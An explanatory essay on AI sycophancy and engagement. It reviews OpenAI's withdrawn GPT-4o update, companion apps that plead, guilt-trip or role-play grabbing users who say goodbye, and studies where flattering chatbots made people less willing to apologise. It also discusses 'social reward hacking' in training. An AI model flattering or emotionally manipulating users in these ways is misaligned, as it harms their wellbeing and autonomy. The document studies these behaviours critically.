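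### An update that testers liked and OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and had begun withdrawing it by 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making the higher-scoring kind more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added another, based on how often users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

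Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is about to quit her job to sell candles. A candid answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total score and helpfulness the rest, the candid answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training will favour flattery even if nobody at the company wanted it. OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this happened, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

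Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's accounts don't give the number of users who complained, and those users may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up, so the episode doesn't show that people enjoy flattery until somebody points it out. A person can also enjoy the first few compliments and then tire of them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody found out whether people would have kept using it.

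### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and said it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some users wanted more time to move creative work to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and the protests resumed. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the hosts of a live podcast received thousands of messages about the model while interviewing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

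These users praised GPT-4o in public, so they don't fit the pattern of people who disparage a product and use it anyway. They weren't asking for the April update, which had been gone for months. They missed a model they found warm, which doesn't necessarily mean they wanted flattery.

By late January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were choosing GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. A forecaster who judged demand by the volume of protest would probably have guessed far too high.

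The 0.1% understates GPT-4o's appeal because people without a paid subscription couldn't choose it. If 5% of users could choose it, 2% of those users did. OpenAI had also used the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Some people who liked GPT-4o's manner may have found enough of it in the newer models.

### Companions that don't want users to leave

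Some companion apps send emotional messages when a user tries to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by saying goodbye to each one 200 times. In each of the 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o wrote four messages to the companion in place of an ordinary user, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply.

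Five of the apps replied manipulatively in 37% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics.

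The popularity of the five apps doesn't show that people like being treated this way, because people choose a companion before they can know how it will respond to a goodbye. On some apps, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and users who chose a character in a melodrama may have wanted possessive replies.

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly varied the companion's reply. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

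| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
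| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than a plain goodbye did, but the most effective one kept them for less than a minute and a half longer. The researchers describe the largest effect as a fourteenfold increase in engagement. That ratio is so high because people who received a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages.

Those who stayed weren't doing so for pleasure. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, a hint that the companion had more to say made participants more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant had restated their intention to leave. Many were being polite. One person, after repeated pleas from the companion, reassured it that it had been "more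 than enough".

A forecaster who treated the extra minutes as revealed preference would therefore misread them. A person who asks "What is it?" when somebody says "one more thing" wants to hear the rest of the sentence, but may not want a companion that talks this way. The intention-to-quit ratings are a little closer to a choice between products, and three of the tactics raised them substantially. The hint did not, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

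These tactics may add little to a company's total use. In three sets of real or experimental conversations, between 12% and 23% included a goodbye. Suppose users say goodbye in 20% of conversations, the app replies manipulatively to 37% of those, and each manipulative reply adds 44 seconds, the average for the five tactics. The average gain is then about three seconds per conversation. If conversations last 15 minutes, the company would lose the whole gain if the replies drove away one user in 250. The gain would be larger among the most engaged users, who said goodbye in more than half of their conversations.

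All the ratings of intention to quit come from people reading about a fictional app, so the real effect on quitting could be larger or smaller. A company could measure it by randomly giving some users plain goodbyes for several months and comparing how many in each group stayed.

### Users who preferred a sycophantic adviser

Sycophancy is harder to recognise than a clingy goodbye because it can pass for good judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice online. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts in which, according to a Reddit community, the poster had behaved badly towards someone. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

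Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

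People who talked to the approving version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. On average, they also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of returning 13% higher. The second figure is a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, not a 13% increase in the number of people who would return.

The researchers didn't ask these people what they thought of flattery, so the study doesn't show whether they chose it while claiming to dislike it. Many described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and people who talked to the disapproving one described it that way about as often. Someone who dislikes being flattered can sincerely prefer an approving chatbot if she thinks its praise is impartial. She would tell a pollster that she wants honest advice and believe that she was getting it.

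The disapproving version is also a harsh comparison. A man who explains why he left a friend out of a party may not want to hear that his behaviour was morally unacceptable, even if he isn't looking for praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral version. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral version difficult to design.

### Users who didn't want more sycophancy

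Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a different conclusion about demand. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger, investing in shares, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes to one of two kinds of chatbot.

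The researchers designed the first chatbot to resemble ordinary consumer chatbots, and it was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported what the user was inclined to do. The second had an added instruction to help users feel confident in their leanings and reasons, which raised the share to 77%.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future task. They knew the researchers might carry out one of their choices, though this happened for only 1% of participants. The extra sycophancy lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points on a five-point scale and enjoyment by 0.03 points. It reduced the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%, a difference that chance could explain.

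These effects are too small to show that people dislike flattery, but with more than 10,000 conversations, Conlon and Schwardmann would probably have noticed if participants strongly preferred it. The model mattered more. Participants weren't told which model they were using, but they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on GPT-4o. The protesters wanted the opposite, though someone who spends three minutes on a tax estimate has little opportunity to miss a model they were attached to.

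### Why the experiments disagree

| | Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers compared | A chatbot that approved and one that disapproved | A typically sycophantic chatbot and a more sycophantic one |
| What people discussed | A conflict in their own lives | Decisions about money, policy and other matters |
| Chatbots each person tried | One | Usually several |
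| How the researchers measured demand | Stated likelihood of returning | Choice of the same or a different chatbot, with a small chance of counting |
| Effect of more sycophancy on demand | 0.6 points higher out of 7 | 1.5 percentage points lower |

The two results may not conflict. Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. So they compared disapproval with a typical level of sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical level with a higher one. Suppose people rate a disapproving chatbot 4.7 out of 7, a typical one 5.3, and a gushing one 5.2. Sycophancy would then raise demand by 0.6 points in the first comparison and lower it by 0.1 in the second. Both results would be correct, because people like some support but not an unlimited amount.

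The subject of the conversation could also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann think sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-regard is involved. A person who has quarrelled with her sister, for example, has a stake in being right and no financial reason to admit she was wrong. Many of the researchers' tasks, however, paid participants more for better decisions, so empty encouragement could cost them money.

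Participants in the second experiment could also compare chatbots. If one chatbot raises a drawback that another never mentioned, the one that left it out may look like a flatterer. People who talked to only one chatbot could not make this comparison. In ordinary life most people probably use one assistant for nearly everything, so the experiment by Cheng and colleagues may be more realistic on this point.

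To find out which difference matters, a researcher could have people discuss both kinds of topic with a chatbot randomly assigned to be critical, typical or gushing. Participants would then choose a chatbot for the following week. If they prefer the typical one for both topics, the level of sycophancy explains the disagreement. If they prefer the gushing one for quarrels but not for tax bills, the subject explains it.

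Such an experiment should also record each person's opinion of flattery beforehand, because neither team reports whether people who object to it choose differently. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which downsides they saw in AI, and found that talking to the ordinary chatbot affected the decisions of those who named flattery about as much as everyone else's. The same answers could show whether these people were less likely to ask for the more sycophantic chatbot again.

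### Experts who expected flattery to do more

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict how the ordinary chatbot would affect decisions. About 85% correctly expected it to be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that, if it was, it would polarise choices by moving people who had leaned in opposite directions further apart. Instead, it brought them closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Senior researchers were about as likely to make this mistake as junior ones.

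The most likely reason is that even a sycophantic chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked. If 62% of its arguments supported the user, 38% did not, and people who already favour one side have probably thought less about the other. People also made more accurate decisions in tasks with a correct answer. The extra sycophancy removed most of the moderating effect, so flattery pushed people towards their original leanings, but not enough to outweigh the useful advice.

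These experts overestimated how much a disparaged feature of a chatbot affects people's decisions. They weren't predicting how many people would want the chatbot, but a forecaster with the same belief might assume that users will always choose the most flattering assistant and predict too much demand for it.

The result also suggests that people who dislike flattery may use flattering products because they have few alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Someone who wants help with her taxes and hates being flattered can't easily buy one without the other. Her use of ChatGPT shows that she finds the whole package worth having, but it is little evidence of what she would choose if a company sold the help without the flattery.

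### Wrong about their own reasons

People can misdescribe what they want even when they have no reason to be embarrassed. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI system to draft an email for them. They wrote 16 scenarios that differed in urgency, effort, the importance of the sender, and whether the email was routine. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the one in each pair where they would rather have help.

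Afterwards, participants ranked the four features by how much each had mattered. Urgency ranked first on average, but it had almost no overall relationship with their choices. Only effort clearly predicted what they chose. About 20% of the explanations participants gave as they made each choice mentioned urgency, compared with 66% in their reflections at the end. Urgency seems to come easily to mind as a reason when people look back.

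Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Urgency's average rank was 2.06 and effort's was 2.18, so participants thought the two mattered almost equally. Urgency may also have had opposite effects for different emails, which can cancel out in an average. People tended to want help with urgent emails that were routine but not with those that were unusual, though this pattern could be due to chance.

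Relying on what participants said made predictions only slightly less accurate. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of their 750 choices, while one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, a difference of 27 choices. Giving all four features equal weight predicted 58.9%. The behaviour-based rule had an advantage because the researchers derived it from what participants had chosen. The choices also concerned imaginary emails.

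Even so, the study is a reason to treat surveys of AI features with caution. If people can misjudge why they want help with an email, they can also misjudge whether warmth or flattery draws them to an assistant.

### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within an hour or so. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for four weeks to see whether their reactions lasted. The study recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday.

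The researchers made five versions of the same model using a *steering vector*, an adjustment to a model's internal workings that strengthens or weakens a trait. The versions ranged from cold and formal to intensely *relationship-seeking*, meaning that they joked, expressed emotion, confided in users and showed an interest in them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either personal matters or politics.

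In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than at first and the cold ones more so. A company that chose between them after one conversation would have correctly identified the more popular version but overestimated its later lead by a factor of nearly three. OpenAI may have made a similar mistake with its April update.

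People's attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their sadness increased over the month, and faster among those with warm versions, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, people who had talked to a warm version also rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future about 6 points higher out of 100. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warm versions had made no clear difference to their intentions. So a single pleasant chat may do little for long-term demand, even if it changes what people say they would choose immediately afterwards.

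Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of *liking*, the pleasure people get from something, from *wanting*, the desire to continue with it. They estimate that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and 41% liked it less, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. Liking and wanting therefore moved together slightly more often than chance would produce.

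The random assignment gives better evidence that warmth contributes to the pattern. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version of the AI, and people liked the most intense version less. This resembles the pattern that would reconcile the sycophancy experiments, although an AI can be affectionate without agreeing with everything a person says. Companies may already be approaching the peak. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point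 scale. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found no clear increase in sycophancy since 2024.

After a month, people who used warm versions were no healthier emotionally or socially than people who used cold ones. Those who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the personal group did about as well as people who had talked to an AI only once, so they may have missed some benefit of the political discussions rather than been harmed. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, however.

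Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on heavy chatbot use and loneliness is also hard to interpret because people usually decide for themselves how much to chat. Suppose a trial asks everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, and those who choose to chat for an hour are lonelier at the end. The extra conversation may have displaced time with friends, or lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking. Researchers can be much more confident when comparing a trial's randomly assigned groups than when comparing light and heavy users within each group.

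It is also unclear how much people in the four-week trial would have used the AI if nobody had asked them to, because they followed a schedule and Kirk and colleagues measured demand mainly by asking about feelings and intentions. However, participants could choose to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds that a person said goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. But people may say goodbye out of politeness, as many users did when their AI companions begged them to stay. A better test of wanting would be to leave all five versions available for another month, without a schedule or reminders, and count how often people came back to each.

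## Whether an assistant should follow words, behaviour or wellbeing

A forecaster only has to predict how often people will use an assistant, but its developer also has to decide what the assistant should try to do for them. When people's words and behaviour conflict, the assistant can't follow both. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several targets a developer could choose. Four such targets matter most for products that people disparage but use: users' behaviour, stated wishes, reflective preferences and wellbeing.

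### The case for each target and its main weakness

The best reason to follow people's behaviour is that they usually know their own lives better than a developer does. A man who watches a dating show every night gives up an hour of his evening for it, whereas calling it garbage takes no effort and may only be what his colleagues expect to hear. Behaviour is also practical to follow because, as Gabriel points out, the data are available and an assistant can respond to them in real time.

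But people also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. Developers often allow for mistakes with a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to

exp(*βU*)

where *U* is how much the person values the option and *β* is how reliably they choose what they value most. Suppose *β* is 1, and the man watches the show on 73 evenings out of 100 and reads a novel on the other 27. The formula implies that he values the show about one unit more than the novel, and that the evenings with the novel were random slips. If he is in fact too tired to resist the show and regrets it, the 73 evenings were the mistakes. Collecting more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

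Following what people say respects their right to run their own lives. A woman who tells an assistant to stop praising her work shouldn't have to prove she means it, and she can change her mind later. The main weakness of this approach is that stigma distorts what people say. An assistant that treated every disparaging remark as an instruction would take away things people wanted. People also misjudge their own reasons, as they did when choosing emails they wanted help with. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) explains that people often know which option they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. The paper recommends adding stated preferences to behavioural data instead of replacing one with the other.

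A person's reflective preferences, meaning what she would choose after ideal reflection, seem a good guide because they correct for haste and ignorance but leave her to choose her own goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that developers need more than revealed preferences, which can be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances. But nobody can observe reflective preferences, so developers have to estimate them and may mistake their own taste for the user's better judgement. If everyone at a company thinks dating shows are stupid, they will easily believe that a viewer would stop watching if he thought about it. Gabriel adds that even rational, well-informed people can want to harm themselves or others.

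Most people hope an assistant will improve their wellbeing, and researchers can at least try to measure it. Gabriel argues that people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which goals are rational. Most accounts of wellbeing include health, security and relationships. An assistant that aimed to improve wellbeing wouldn't help a user hurt herself just because she asked.

An assistant that follows wellbeing risks being paternalistic. Suppose a woman spends her evenings caring for her dying father, and her mood and sleep suffer. An assistant that aimed to improve her wellbeing scores might urge her to hire a nurse and go out with friends. But she may fully understand how caring for him affects her and still want to be with him.

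### How engagement can rise while users lose

Following behaviour can go wrong even when a company wants only to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a company, which can see only how much people use its product.

The model divides each user into a planner, who thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen. A session works like this:

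1. The planner decides whether to open the app, taking into account that it may be hard to stop.
2. After each item, such as a video or a message, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's *moreishness*.
3. If the impulsive self doesn't react, the planner decides whether to stay or leave.
4. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the planner still wants more. Once the planner has had enough, further items bring no benefit, but the user can't leave until the impulsive self loses interest.

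Each item is worth *v* to the planner until then, and takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. The average number of items in a session is

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the average net benefit to the user is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The terms containing *q* cover the part of the session the planner wanted, and those containing *p* cover whatever the user consumed after that. If *S* would be negative, the planner doesn't open the app.

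Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The planner wants five items on average and gains 2 from each, so a session with no moreishness is worth 10. The company then tries out increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (16.5 if the user still opened the app) | 0 (−1.5 if the user still opened the app) |

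Every change up to 0.9 looks like a success, because sessions have nearly tripled in length. After one more small step, a session leaves the user worse off, and they stop opening the app. With content like this, sessions are longest just before people quit, when they no longer gain anything from the product. That could explain why some of an app's heaviest users suddenly delete it.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the company finds content that keeps the planner interested for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions double to ten items and their value doubles to 20. Raising *p* to five sixths at the old *q* also doubles sessions to ten items, but reduces their value to 5. The company sees ten items in both cases. Use can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. An assistant that takes ten messages to give an answer that needed one records more use, though the user would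 have preferred the short version.

In practice, users would quit at different points because they have different things to go back to. With the same content, a person whose time elsewhere is worth 1.5 per item would quit once moreishness passed 0.83, but someone whose time is worth 0.5 would stay until it reached 0.96. As the content became more moreish, the company would see longer sessions among the remaining users, who would be the people with the least to do elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies track how many people use a product as well as how long they stay.

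They also suggest some direct tests. A company could ask people how worthwhile their sessions were and see whether the longest ones get worse ratings. It could interrupt sessions to suggest a break, which should make little difference to people who still want more but prompt many of the others to leave. It could also count how many users choose to add such breaks to their own feeds.

The model assumes that a person's plans are a better guide to what is good for him than his impulses. This is reasonable for someone who eats a whole bowl of crisps and wishes he hadn't. But a man might plan to watch documentaries because his colleagues would respect that, then watch a dating show and enjoy it. In that case, his impulses could be the better guide. The model also leaves out habits, which had a large effect in the experiment where researchers paid people to use their phones less.

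### Ranking posts by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what would change if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

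Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so users' words and behaviour agreed overall. They disagreed on political tweets, where participants preferred the latest ones to the algorithm's by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection was also angrier and more partisan, and it made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

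The researchers then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. This selection contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the hostility that disappeared had been aimed at the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Tweets from the other side also became rarer. The participants' answers were probably fairly candid, since people who mainly wanted to look tolerant would likely have rejected attacks on their opponents too. A feed that gives people what they sincerely ask for can therefore still leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

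When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, attacks on the other side fell sharply without making the selection more one-sided. But this required adding a goal that users hadn't asked for. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. Nobody used the reordered feeds, so the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back to them.

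### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried to get closer to reflective preferences. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and trained algorithms to predict both answers from people's reactions to other articles.

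In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one recommendation based on their predicted actual preference, their predicted ideal preference, or chance. The algorithm that predicted ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the one that predicted actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one, but everyone then read the recommended article. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms' recommendations differed.

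| | Recommendation based on actual preference | Recommendation based on ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company would choose the actual algorithm if it judged by clicks, but would narrowly favour the ideal one if it judged by people's intention to return. Participants also said they would pay 19% more a month for the ideal service. Serving people's ideals might therefore cost a company less than it would expect from its click data.

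Nobody had to pay, however, and the researchers didn't count how many people came back. Someone who has just read about pensions may feel obliged to say it was time well spent. The question about ideals may have the same problem, because people could answer it with what they think a respectable person reads. The film rental customers had ideals too, and kept their serious films slightly longer than their other films. A better test would offer people both services for several months, and measure how much they used each one and how they were doing at the end.

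### When an assistant changes what people want

An assistant that talks to a person every day might change her tastes, though a single article is unlikely to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form some of their preferences through such interactions. If so, a developer who tries only to satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish an assistant that respects its users from one that has influenced what they want. In the 28-day ChatGPT study, for example, people who discussed personal matters became more willing to confide in an AI. Some may have discovered it was useful and others become dependent on it, but both groups would give the same answer in a survey.

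In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose judging an AI system partly by how it affects a user's psychology and relationships over time, which they call *socioaffective alignment*. They warn of *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues, such as flattery, to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it, as it did with the flattery in OpenAI's April update.

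The paper describes three conflicts that can arise within one person. What she wants now may conflict with what would help her later. She may want the assistant's advice but also want her decisions to remain her own. And relying on an AI for company may weaken her relationships with other people.

An assistant would also look more valuable than it is if its user lost touch with other people. In the numerical example above, suppose the user's friends stop calling because she spends every evening on the app. If this lowers the value of her time elsewhere from 1 to 0.5 per item, the net benefit of a session with no moreishness rises from 10 to 12.5. The app is no better and her life is worse, but she now has more reason to use it, and she could truthfully say, after calm thought, that she would struggle without it.

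Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any version of a person's preferences can settle what a general-purpose assistant should do. When someone's values change, there may be no neutral way to decide whether the earlier or the later ones should count. They suggest that developers instead ask how a good assistant would behave. In their view, a good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants, and helps her with difficult choices without making them for her. It considers the values behind her requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. Preferences are still useful in this approach as evidence about how to help.

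When companies pay people to compare an AI's answers during training, they usually already ask which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which one the rater would enjoy. But people can disagree about what a good assistant would do, just as a man's friends might disagree about whether to tell him that he drinks too much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to negotiate such standards. Gabriel similarly argues for principles that combine a user's directions with limits on harm, and for choosing those principles by a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

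The right balance may also depend on the assistant's job. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes assistants that act as a user's proxy and copy her attitude to risk from tools for which the developer sets the attitude to risk. An assistant that books restaurants can reasonably copy its user's willingness to risk not getting a table at a crowded new place, but few people would want an AI companion to copy a user's recklessness when he is drunk and angry.

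### A man who says his companion is worthless

Suppose a widower in his sixties talks to an AI companion for an hour every night. He enjoys the conversations but tells his sister the companion is worthless.

| Target | What the companion would do | How this could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Carry on, and perhaps try to be more engaging | He may stay because he finds it hard to stop or has little else to do |
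| Stated wishes | Wind down the conversations, if it takes "worthless" at face value | He may have said it so that his sister wouldn't laugh at him |
| Reflective preference | Help him talk as much as he would choose to in advance | Months of conversations may have shaped that choice |
| Wellbeing | Carry on if his life is going better, and encourage him to cut down if it isn't | He may prefer the companion to whatever would raise his scores |

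His remark to his sister wasn't a request, so the companion can follow his stated wishes without acting on it. If he told the companion to stop messaging him after eleven, it should stop, whatever his reasons.

He might have said this to his sister because he is ashamed of enjoying the conversations, or because he regrets how much time he spends on them. He might also sincerely mean that the companion is no substitute for his wife, and still want to talk to it tomorrow. Offering him a few simple choices would help tell shame from regret.

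| Offer or question | If he is ashamed | If he regrets his use |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous questionnaire | He says that he values the companion | He still says that he wants to use it less |
| A way to hide the app from visitors | He accepts | He has little use for it |
| A limit that he sets in the morning for that night | He declines, or sets a generous one | He accepts, and keeps the limit the following week |
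| A suggested break after half an hour | He usually carries on | He often stops for the night |

No single answer would show conclusively whether a man feels shame or regret about using an app. An ashamed man might set a limit only so he can tell his sister he is cutting down, and a man who feels both shame and regret might want to hide the app and limit his use of it.

The companion is badly placed to ask the widower whether he would like to talk to it less, because he might be too polite to say yes. In the experiments on goodbyes, many people kept talking to a companion out of politeness. He would probably answer more honestly on a settings screen at breakfast than if the companion asked him at midnight.

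If he is only ashamed, the companion should keep his conversations private and not press him to stop or to tell anyone. In that case, what he says about it in public is a poor measure of how much he values it. Ash and colleagues suspect this is true of romantic companions. If he regrets his use, the companion should help him set a limit, make it hard to override on the same night, and let him leave when he says goodnight. If he misses his wife, it should take him at his word and not try to persuade him that it can replace her.

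In all three cases, it would also be sensible to monitor his wellbeing, with his permission. His nightly visits would be stronger evidence that the companion is good for him if he had plenty of other things to do. If he starts turning down invitations from his sister, the companion should plainly point this out and encourage him to go, but leave the decision to him. Overriding his wishes is easier to justify when his life is in danger than when his loneliness score has risen by a point.

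### What companies and laws require

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its AI systems should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The company's safety work on dependence relies largely on measuring harm. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it will test future models for emotional reliance as part of its standard safety testing. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to discourage people from becoming exclusively attached to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

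The Decoder reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence. With 800 million users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The count depends on how dependence is defined. A definition based on exclusive attachment could miss the widower if he still sees his sister but regrets half his conversations. The Decoder also notes a commercial difficulty, since emotional attachment can increase engagement.

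ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. OpenAI could use these reminders to run the test that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. If it showed them to a randomly chosen group of users, it could measure how many people leave when interrupted, and in which kinds of conversation.

Anthropic's approach is closer to reflective preference. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, and Claude can provide emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. This standard would give the widower more say than a clinical definition would, but it is harder to test because someone has to judge what he would endorse.

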